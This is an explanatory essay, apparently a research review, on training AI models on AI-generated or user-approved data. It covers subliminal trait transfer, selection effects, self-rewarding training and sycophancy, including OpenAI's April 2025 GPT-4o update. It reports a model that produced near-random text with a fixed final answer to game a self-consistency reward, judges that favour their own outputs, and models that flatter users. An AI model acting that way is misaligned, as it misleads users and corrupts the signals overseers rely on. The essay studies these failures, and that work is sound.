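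The mad cow comparison better suits a different effect, subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a "student" model on the numbers. When they later ask the student for its favourite animal, it may answer "cat" much more often than before.

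As with contaminated feed, the training data can look harmless and still carry the trait. Subliminal learning also has something like a species barrier. Small differences in the prion protein between species can hinder conversion, and Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning generally required the teacher and student to share a starting point. Their mathematical explanation is that if the two models start with the same weights, a small enough training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any data can't move the student away from the teacher's trait.

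Preferences can sometimes cross that barrier, just as BSE crossed to humans and caused variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on a teacher model's numbers and counted how many developed a stronger preference than every student in a control group. For small Pythia language models, 97% did when teacher and student came from the same model, but only 16% to 19% did when their starting weights differed. The typical increase in those successful runs was one or two percentage points, compared with 35 for matching models. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from its numbers, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matching models.

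Unlike prions, which multiply, subliminal traits have so far faded from one generation to the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls and passed the preference down ten generations through training data made up only of numbers. Each generation started as a fresh copy of the same original model. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the next generation in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. After the first step, the average gain was about 0.9, meaning that each generation mentioned owls about 90% as often as the one before. The researchers chose two of the three chains partly because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the trait might disappear sooner in a typical chain.

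Some of the later models resembled animals that carry prions without symptoms. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction that precedes each conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers. Adding the same shift to the original model made it mention owls in about 19% of its answers.

There may be no single infectious item in the data either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in a set of larger models. Number frequencies alone can therefore carry much of the trait, so removing a few suspicious sequences wouldn't necessarily stop it from being passed on.

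Subliminal traits are also much more fragile than prions, which can remain infectious after 24 hours of dry heat at 160 °C. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the instruction it had seen in training, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% for the untrained model. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights of a smaller model, so LoRA isn't essential, but results from one setup may not carry over to another.

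### What inbreeding does

Making Science Public's *‘Habsburg AI’* (2026) traces the phrase to a tweet by the academic Jathan Sadowski in February 2023. Sadowski used it for a system trained so heavily on other AI systems' output that it becomes "an inbred mutant, likely with exaggerated, grotesque features".

*The Role of Inbreeding in the Extinction of a European Royal Dynasty* (Alvarez, Ceballos and Quinteiro, 2009) reconstructs the Spanish Habsburgs' family tree from records of more than 3,000 people and calculates each king's inbreeding coefficient, *F*. This is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both descend from the same copy in a shared ancestor. The coefficient rose from 0.025 for Philip I, the dynasty's founder, to 0.254 for Charles II, who died without children. The child of a brother and sister normally has a coefficient of 0.25.

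Inbreeding can cause harm by pairing up recessive variants, which do little damage when a person also has a healthy copy of the gene. Suppose 1% of the copies of a gene in a population are harmful. A child of unrelated parents gets two harmful copies with a probability of 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. For an inbred child, the probability is

0.01*F* + 0.01²(1 − *F*).

The first term covers the case where both copies of a gene come from the same ancestral copy, so if one is harmful, the other is too. For Charles II, the risk comes to about 1 in 380, or 26 times the usual risk. The resulting loss of health or fertility is called inbreeding depression. *Inbreeding Depression in Wild Mammals* concludes that the evidence favours matching harmful copies as the explanation over the main alternative, that having two different copies of a gene is itself an advantage.

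In this example, inbreeding has changed only how copies of the harmful variant are paired, not how common the variant is. Random drift, by contrast, can make a harmful variant universal in a small population, which *Inbreeding load in finite populations from dominant and overdominant mutations* treats as a separate danger called mutational meltdown. The remedies also differ. If Charles's father had married an unrelated woman, their children's inbreeding coefficient would have been zero, but a variant lost to drift returns only with a migrant or a new mutation.

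Model collapse involves drift, which also usually accompanies inbreeding in small, closed populations. But it has no counterpart to inbreeding depression in the strict sense, because a language model doesn't hold paired copies of what it has learned, with a healthy copy masking a harmful one.

The Habsburg comparison also doesn't make clear what the output will look like. Sadowski expected grotesque features, but in 2024 the writer Ed Zitron used the same phrase to predict increasingly generic and empty text. Both outcomes appeared in the MAD experiments, where images became warped at λ = 1 and increasingly alike when the researchers favoured quality, a choice that neither biological name suggests.

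Less variety isn't always harmful, either. Maize breeders deliberately inbreed plants for several generations, then cross the resulting lines to produce vigorous, uniform hybrids. *Mathematical modelling for variations of inbreeding populations fitness* explains that if recessive variants cause the harm from inbreeding, such crosses should on average do better than the original outbred population. Similarly, losing the ability to write poetry doesn't matter for a model that only has to extract dates from invoices.

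Repeated inbreeding can remove harmful recessive variants, because plants that inherit two copies are exposed to natural selection, and the badly affected ones leave fewer offspring. This process is called purging. According to *The evolutionary ecology of inbreeding depression in wild plant populations*, regularly inbred populations should lose most of their harmful recessive variants this way. A closed chain of models has no equivalent unless someone or something discards the bad outputs before the next round.

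### Which expectations hold up

Someone who took each name literally would expect different things from the MAD experiments.

| Question | If it worked like mad cow disease | If it worked like inbreeding | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a closed loop safe if it starts with sound data? | Yes, if there are no prions in the feed | No, variety still shrinks | No |
| Can a little recycled output do serious harm? | Yes | Unlikely | Modest amounts often helped when fresh real data kept arriving |
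| Can fresh material repair a damaged line? | No | Yes, to a large extent | Yes, if it arrived every round |
| Will the output become strange or uniform? | No clear expectation | Either | It depended on whether sampling favoured quality |

Inbreeding is the better comparison for ordinary model collapse, as long as the reader thinks of a small, isolated population rather than an inherited deformity like the Habsburg jaw. The mad cow comparison is more useful as a warning about where training data came from, because filtering out every visible sign of a trait may not remove the trait itself.

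## What changes when outputs are selected before they are reused?

In most of the experiments on random drift and model collapse, researchers trained each model on the previous model's unfiltered output. Companies usually generate many outputs, discard some and train on the rest. Chance then matters less, and what later models produce depends largely on the criteria used to select outputs.

### Measuring selection with the Price equation

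Evolutionary biologists describe one round of selection with an equation that George Price, a former chemist, published in 1970. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the change in the trait's average is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *z*) / *W̄*.

Here *z* is the value of any measurable trait, such as the length of a text. *W* is fitness, the number of copies an individual leaves in the next generation, and *W̄* is the average fitness. The covariance, Cov(*W*, *z*), is the average of *W* × *z* minus the product of the averages of *W* and *z*. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Some biologists, as in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, first divide each individual's fitness by the average, which gives the same result.

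In a pipeline that generates many texts and keeps some, a text has a fitness of 1 if it goes into the next model's training data and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model writes four drafts of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and an editor keeps the two longest. The average length is 250 words and the average fitness is 0.5. The average of fitness times length (*W* × *z*) is (300 + 400)/4 = 175. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 0.5 × 250 = 125, leaves a covariance of 50 between fitness and length. Dividing that by the average fitness gives an increase of 100 words, which matches the rise from 250 words across all four drafts to 350 across the two kept.

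The calculation assumes that the next model writes at the length it was trained on. The full equation has a second term to account for any difference, which Gardner (2020) calls transmission in *Price's equation made clear*. This separates two causes that are easy to confuse. In the "sofa" and "couch" example, the first term, the covariance, measures the effect of the editor's preference for "sofa", and the second measures the effect of the model exaggerating its own leanings. Random drift also contributes to the covariance in any single round, because the texts that happen to survive differ a little from the rest. Gardner removes this effect by using expected fitness, which is the same for every text if the choice is random.

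The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't predict what an editor will choose. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends it to the methods that adjust a neural network's weights, where it also divides a change into parts. In practice, the equation is useful for drawing attention to the covariance, which anyone with the kept and discarded texts can measure.

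Correctness works as a trait as well. Score each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, so that the average is the share of correct answers, *p*. If a filter keeps a fraction *a* of the correct answers and *b* of the wrong ones, the equation becomes

Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / *W̄*.

If 30% of a model's answers are correct and a filter keeps 90% of those but only 10% of the wrong ones, 79% of the remaining answers are correct. If the next model reproduces that share exactly, a second round of filtering raises it to 97%. But a filter that keeps correct and wrong answers at the same rate only shrinks the dataset. And if the model never answers correctly, even a perfect filter can't help, because selection can only increase the share of answers that the model already sometimes gives.

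Selection can also reduce variety without changing the average. If the editor had kept the drafts of 200 and 300 words, the covariance would have been zero and the average length would have stayed at 250, but the shortest and longest drafts would be gone.

### Matching the record or meeting a standard

The Price equation covers a single round. Theorem 2 in Riis's paper on text ecosystems covers the long run. It compares two ways of choosing what to publish, again using simple models that predict each symbol from the previous few.

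The theorem depends on an idea of depth. Suppose the public record is 001001001…, and a model with a memory of one symbol learns from it. The model learns that 1 is always followed by 0, and that 0 is followed by either symbol equally often. Because the record has structure beyond the model's memory, the model will sometimes write 000 or 101, neither of which occurs in the record. Riis calls a record shallow if a short-memory model can reproduce even its longer patterns at the right frequencies.

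In what Riis calls descriptive publication, writers may plan several symbols ahead, but their only standard is the statistics of the existing record. Only shallow records stay unchanged under this process, because short-memory writers keep breaking up longer patterns and nobody has a reason to restore them. Once the record is shallow, planning ahead brings no benefit, because writers would publish the same text without it.

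Under normative publication, writers apply a standard of quality or correctness, such as whether a program passes its tests. The standard can come from the writer's own reasoning. For example, a mathematician can check a proof against the rules of logic, even if the proof is much longer than anything a short-memory model could keep track of. Riis proves that the record can then settle into a stable state that remains deep, provided the standard requires structure that short-memory models can't produce. Riis's proof covers rules that make better texts more likely to be published, but not every strict pass-or-fail filter.

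Riis compared the two rules over 40 generations, using a five-symbol alphabet and models with a two-symbol memory. In each generation, ordinary models wrote 20% of the new record and planning agents wrote the other 80%. In the descriptive run, the planning agents reused five-symbol blocks from the current record. In the normative run, they took blocks from a fixed target whose structure extended beyond the ordinary models' memory.

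Riis measured depth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average number of extra bits needed to encode a block using the short-memory model's predictions. It is zero for a shallow record and can't exceed 4.64 bits in this setup. The descriptive run ended below 0.00001 bits. For the normative run, Riis gives 2.57 bits in the figure's caption and in the appendix, but 0.109 in a label on the figure itself.

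The larger number is almost certainly right. Riis also reports a total difference of 1.47, out of a possible 2, between the two sets of block probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result linking the two measures, implies that a difference that large requires a divergence of at least 1.56 bits. The label may come from an earlier version of the experiment.

Neither run is a demanding test of the theory. The normative agents had a target that could never degrade, and it supplied most of the record in every generation, much as a steady flow of real data would. That target was also random, so a deep record isn't necessarily a good one. The descriptive run had little deep structure to lose because its starting text came from a short-memory rule.

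A filter can even make text duller. In another experiment, Riis had a model of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction favour words that would let it continue for several steps without reaching unfamiliar word pairs. The model relied on its full memory for longer, but its text became more repetitive. Selecting for finished work can also cause problems if it removes failed attempts. A later model can learn what a correct proof looks like from a collection of correct proofs, but it may also need examples of dead ends to learn how to find one.

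### Verifiers and human curators

Selection by a verifier comes closest to Riis's normative rule. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model learns from its own output, but the checks add information that the output alone doesn't contain. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) names DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series as leading models whose developers scaled up this kind of training.

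*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses chains in which a verifier filters each round's synthetic data. Filtering helps at first because it removes noise. In the long run, however, the chain converges on the verifier's knowledge, and a biased verifier steers it away from the truth. The mathematics covers simplified models, and how verifiers behave in large language models remains an open question. But the concern applies to any imperfect check. If a program's tests miss a certain kind of bug, they give training no signal to remove it, and training may spread the bug if buggy programs are easier to write.

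For many kinds of writing, such as short stories, no program can mark an output right or wrong, so people have to choose which outputs to reuse. They can bring in knowledge and taste that the model lacks, but they also favour any trait that happens to accompany what they like. If curators look for clear explanations and the clearest ones tend to use bullet points, the covariance between fitness and bullet points is positive, and bullet points spread even if nobody wanted more of them. Riis suggests that selection in open-ended prose may reinforce patterns that social or editorial preferences already favour. In the MAD experiments, favouring the most typical images kept quality high but made the images more alike. When the curators are a chatbot's own users, their approval can also reward flattery.

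### Selection by agreement

Many tasks have answers that are expensive or impossible to check by program or by hand, so developers would like models to judge answers themselves. One way is to reward agreement. Gilestro tested an extreme version in a simulation of 60 agents, each with 12 genes, that evolved for 80 generations. Normally an agent's score depended on both the quality of its solution and its agreement with the other agents. When Gilestro removed quality from the score, the population converged confidently on a poor solution.

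Gilestro acknowledges that this outcome is partly built into the rule, because a score that rewards only agreement will produce agreement. The other runs are more informative. When he removed the agents' ability to combine their solutions, they got stuck on solutions that small changes couldn't improve. When he removed the protection for diversity, they settled too early on a worse answer. Neither mechanism made up for the missing check against reality.

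The simulation leaves out the important fact that a language model's most common answer is often correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, answer each problem 32 times and, without showing it the true answers, rewarded every answer that matched the most common one.

At first this worked well. With two of the three training sets, the model's best score on new problems matched that of a model trained with the true answers. With the third, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while training with true answers kept producing gains. As accuracy fell, the reward the model gave itself suddenly rose. It had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question.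 This earned the maximum reward under the rule, since identical answers always agree. Shafayat and colleagues could keep the earlier gains by stopping training in time, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to tell when to stop.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a simple version of this result. For a single question, rewarding the majority answer amplifies the model's existing preference, eventually raising the probability of the initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. If a model initially answers "12" 60% of the time and "15" the other 40%, training will settle on "12" even if the correct answer is 15.

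He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with several other rewards that a model can calculate for itself, including its own confidence. The timing of the fall depended mainly on the model's starting abilities. Adjusting the training settings changed when it happened but didn't prevent it. Collapse didn't occur when they trained models on small sets of problems. The improvement also lasted on tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than finding it, though they describe this evidence as preliminary.

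Starting abilities matter in other kinds of weakly supervised training too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on very few examples, on partly wrong answers, or with rewards based on their own output. Qwen models, which had been pretrained on a lot of mathematics, improved at mathematics and science in all these settings. Llama models without that preparation mostly memorised the training problems. A Llama model also succeeded after extra training on mathematical text and worked reasoning.

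### Why some wrong votes do little harm

Training on majority votes works, which is surprising because a wrong vote rewards a wrong answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines the updates from a large batch of problems into a single adjustment of the model's weights. Wrong votes on different problems push the weights in unrelated directions, so over hundreds of problems their effects mostly cancel out, while correct votes push in a shared direction and add up.

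They tested this on a small Qwen model by comparing the adjustment each kind of reward would produce with the one true answers would produce. On their scale, 1 means the two adjustments point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Agreement with training on true answers |
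|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, with some rewards reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, with some rewards reversed according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, with more rewards reversed according to answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| A reward model trained on preferences | Not applicable | 0.98 |
| Answer length alone | Not applicable | −0.42 |

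Mistakes that followed a common rule ruined the direction of training, while the same number of random mistakes left it intact. The Price equation explains why. Random mistakes make fitness noisier but don't connect it to any particular trait. When Wilson and colleagues reversed the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, they made fitness covary with length in every problem. A widely shared misconception would have a similar effect, so agreement is least trustworthy on questions where a model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

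This cancelling also lets a model correct itself on problems where its majority answer is wrong, although the result for a single question seems to rule that out. A larger Qwen model initially gave a wrong majority answer on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of training on votes about other problems, it got 13 of those 66 right, about three times as many as would change by chance in sampling.

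Training on votes still improved the model less than training on true answers. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the model's majority answer was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on true answers. The runs were also short, and errors from successive steps were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, so a longer run could still end in the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw.

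### Models that favour their own writing

Developers can also ask a model to grade texts directly. If the grader favours its own writing, texts with its quirks are more likely to be selected in every round. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right, and a weak model may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as how much more often a model favours its own wrong answer than it favours a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

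Recent results disagree about how common the bias is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model tested ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers in the group and usually ranked them below competing answers, but still higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Opus first, so this figure alone does not show extreme favouritism.

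*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reached a different conclusion. Seven of ten models rated their own selections higher than those of others. After the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections, no significant self-preference remained on average, though individual models varied considerably. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both results may be correct.

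Using a different model as the judge removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but perhaps not all of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which models favoured other models that came from the same family or behaved similarly. A panel of similar judges could therefore share a bias, which combining their judgements would not cancel out. These studies measured single judgements and didn't train new models on the results. With repeated training, even a modest bias could matter, because a small advantage compounds from round to round, as it did for "sofa".

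### What the progress of leading models shows

Leading developers have already run a version of this experiment at full scale, but without a control group. Gilestro cites documented cases in which more than 98% of the data used for alignment, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, was synthetic. AI-written text has also spread across the web. Liu and Han cite an industry survey of 900,000 English web pages first found in April 2025, in which a detector flagged 74.2% as containing some AI-generated text. Detectors make mistakes, but pretraining data collected since then probably includes a lot of model output.

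Leading models nonetheless kept improving through November 2026, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

The continued improvement of AI models refutes the strongest popular forecast, that training on AI-written text would by now have made each generation worse than the last. It also fits the evidence on selection, because developers filter their data and use verifiers where they can. But it doesn't establish how much selection contributed. Developers also added computing power, improved their methods and collected more data from people, and nobody has published a comparison with an equally large model trained without any synthetic data. Progress might have been faster with cleaner data, or slower without synthetic data.

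The index is also a poor measure of variety. Most benchmarks measure correctness, and a model can become more accurate while the range of things it writes narrows. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, for example, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, but the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers by only 2.6. Most of the gain came from the model giving its favoured answer more consistently. This helps on a mathematics test, where each problem has one right answer, but in a model that writes stories it would mean more stories with the same plot. To detect this narrowing, researchers would need to test successive models on open-ended requests and rare facts, and count how many different good answers each model can still give.

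## Does users' approval make a model more and more sycophantic?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." The correct answer is no. A model may correct this mistake in some responses and agree with it in others. If raters prefer the agreeable answer, preference training will make it more common.

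Researchers have suspected for years that users' approval makes models more sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was common across five AI assistants. They also found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). But in 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had found that large models already agreed with users' opinions before preference training, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026).

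### How ratings change a model's answers

A model trained only to earn high rewards can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Training then looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − (1/β) × KL.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Riis used to measure depth. Here it measures how much the trained model's answers differ from the starting model's. A larger β weakens the KL penalty, so training pushes harder towards reward.

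This problem has an exact solution, which real training only approximates. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a weight, e^(βr), where *r* is the answer's reward. Dividing by the average weight, *Z*, makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Shapira and colleagues show that the resulting change in agreement is

Δ*Ā* = Cov(*A*, e^(βr)) / *Z*,

where *A* is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. This has the form of the Price equation, with e^(βr) as fitness.

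Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 40% of the time, and agreeing answers have a weight of 1.5 while corrections have a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2. The average of agreement times weight is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Subtracting 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 gives a covariance of 0.12. Dividing by 1.2 gives an increase of 0.1, so agreement rises from 40% to 50%.

Even a mild preference for agreement can produce a weight of 1.5. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, on the assumption that the difference between the two rewards is the log of the odds that raters choose one over the other. If raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of pairs, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 1, that gap makes the agreeing answer's weight 1.5 times as large.

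If the developers then use the trained model as the starting point for the next version, with the same ratings, agreement rises to 60%, and after another round to 69%. The raters' preference hasn't changed, and each round multiplies the odds of agreement by the same 1.5, so the rise only looks self-reinforcing. A single round with β three times as large would also have raised agreement from 40% to 69%.

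The KL penalty limits how much the model changes within a round. In the example, the best trade-off between reward and penalty stays at 50% agreement, however long training continues in that round. But if each new version becomes the reference for the next round, the penalty no longer keeps the model close to the original. Using the original model as the reference in every round would hold agreement at 50%.

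Stronger pressure can reverse the direction of change. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually well explained, earn 3. At β = 0.5, agreeing answers have an average weight of 1.65 and corrections 1.35, so agreement rises. At β = 2, the well-explained corrections raise the average for corrections to 41, compared with 7.4 for agreeing answers, so agreement falls.

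### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding a user's mistaken belief, or an objection such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored the answers.

These reward models gave corrections a higher average reward than agreeing answers on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them.

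The researchers then checked whether this tilt predicted behaviour. They had a separate model answer each prompt several times and kept the answer with the highest reward. Strengthening the selection by choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the other prompts.

Part of this result follows from the method, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. But the sorting relied on answers written under special instructions, and the prediction also held for another model's ordinary answers. There is less evidence on training itself. Shapira and colleagues compared one model with a version that had been through preference training and found the trained version more sycophantic.

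The special instructions may also have made the answers' tone more encouraging, and the reward models could have been responding partly to that. All three reward models had at most about 7 billion weights, and companies often use larger private ones.

### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount, λ, from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest λ that prevents an increase in agreement is

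λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections).

If corrections already have the higher average weight, no penalty is needed. In the example, the penalty λ is (ln 1.5)/β, which lowers the weight of agreeing answers from 1.5 to 1, so agreement stays at 40%. Training can still reward other qualities, such as clarity. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to what ordinary preference training would have produced.

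However, the penalty doesn't reduce the original 40%. It also depends on a detector recognising agreement, which can be subtle, as when an answer leaves out an objection. The developers also need to know when a user is wrong, or they would penalise a model for agreeing with a user that Paris is the capital of France. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, the model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

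Shapira and colleagues didn't test their formula, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers. OpenAI has also used a reward aimed at sycophancy, which it described in its GPT-5 documentation after an update to an earlier model went wrong (*This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, 2026).

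### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

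As an invented example, suppose the main signal gives agreeing answers 0.3 less reward than corrections, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 more. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, agreeing answers get 0.14 less reward overall than corrections. If each signal counts for half, they get 0.10 more, even though neither signal has changed.

Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update. It later called that decision wrong. Users' approval had influenced the update twice, first as a training signal and then as a reason to launch.

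By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

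This is strong evidence that users' approval can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. But OpenAI didn't report a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how much those ratings contributed. Because the company withdrew the update within days, it is also unclear what another round of ratings would have done.

The thumbs data also came from the people who had asked the questions. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this may make the bias worse. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it, while an independent rater may know that it's false. The researchers haven't tested this, but there are some clues in existing collections of ratings.

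### How much do people reward agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta graded the answers in three human preference datasets by how much each answer agreed with the user (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026).

| Collection | Who chose the preferred answer | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers taking the part of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
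| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Paid or recruited annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The first two figures are close to the 60% in the worked example, but they include many cases in which the user was right. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

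The collections differed most when users were wrong. For moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The large lead in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, fits the suggestion by Shapira and colleagues. But the collections also differ in topics, instructions and participants, any of which could explain the gap.

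### Sycophancy before preference training

Between pretraining and preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, may matter more to sycophancy than users' ratings do. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The researchers gave every copy three tests, on factual questions, opinions and personal advice.

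Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, each model's score was already at least 92% of what it was afterwards. In one of the biggest later increases, the model OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers rather than human approval.

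The ratings did contain some bias. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy, and in all three model families the preferred answers activated it more than the rejected ones. But the fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly on average, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them.

Part of the disagreement over where sycophancy begins may come from treating different behaviours as one. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only been pretrained already moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and a professor's suggestion moved them more than one from an unreliable source. When a user simply objected to an answer the model had given, these models mostly kept it, while every version with later training gave way more often.

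By contrast, the pretrained models that Yang and colleagues tested abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers under pressure. That test used written answers and increasingly forceful arguments, so it measured something different from how models respond to a bare objection.

Human approval could still be an indirect cause. Much of the text used to fine-tune these open models came from leading AI systems that had already been through preference training. OpenAI also says it fine-tunes on ideal answers written by people or existing models. Flattery that raters rewarded in one model could reach a later model as ordinary training text, before anyone rates the later model's answers. Yang and colleagues couldn't measure this influence because the leading systems' training methods are private.

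### Are newer models more sycophantic?

If the ratings loop kept amplifying sycophancy, each generation of models should generally be more sycophantic than the last. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) checked for this trend by counting the supporting and opposing considerations in models' replies. All the models, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 sycophancy has changed by −0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

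How often current models are sycophantic depends on the test. In *FIGS* (2026), eight models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios designed to elicit sycophancy. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. An instruction to prioritise accuracy cut GPT-6 Astra's failures to 3.1% and Gemini's to 7.4%, so much of the problem was the models' default behaviour rather than an inability to do better.

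The same instruction also made the models colder when some validation was appropriate. In 110 scenarios of this kind, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and the other seven models also did worse.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an even wider range among 14 models, which inappropriately agreed with users in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases. Without any further training, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points.

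Results from real conversations differ from those of tests designed to provoke sycophancy. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained with added data on personal guidance, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 also improved markedly on Sonnet 4.6, though it was slightly more likely to be too discouraging.

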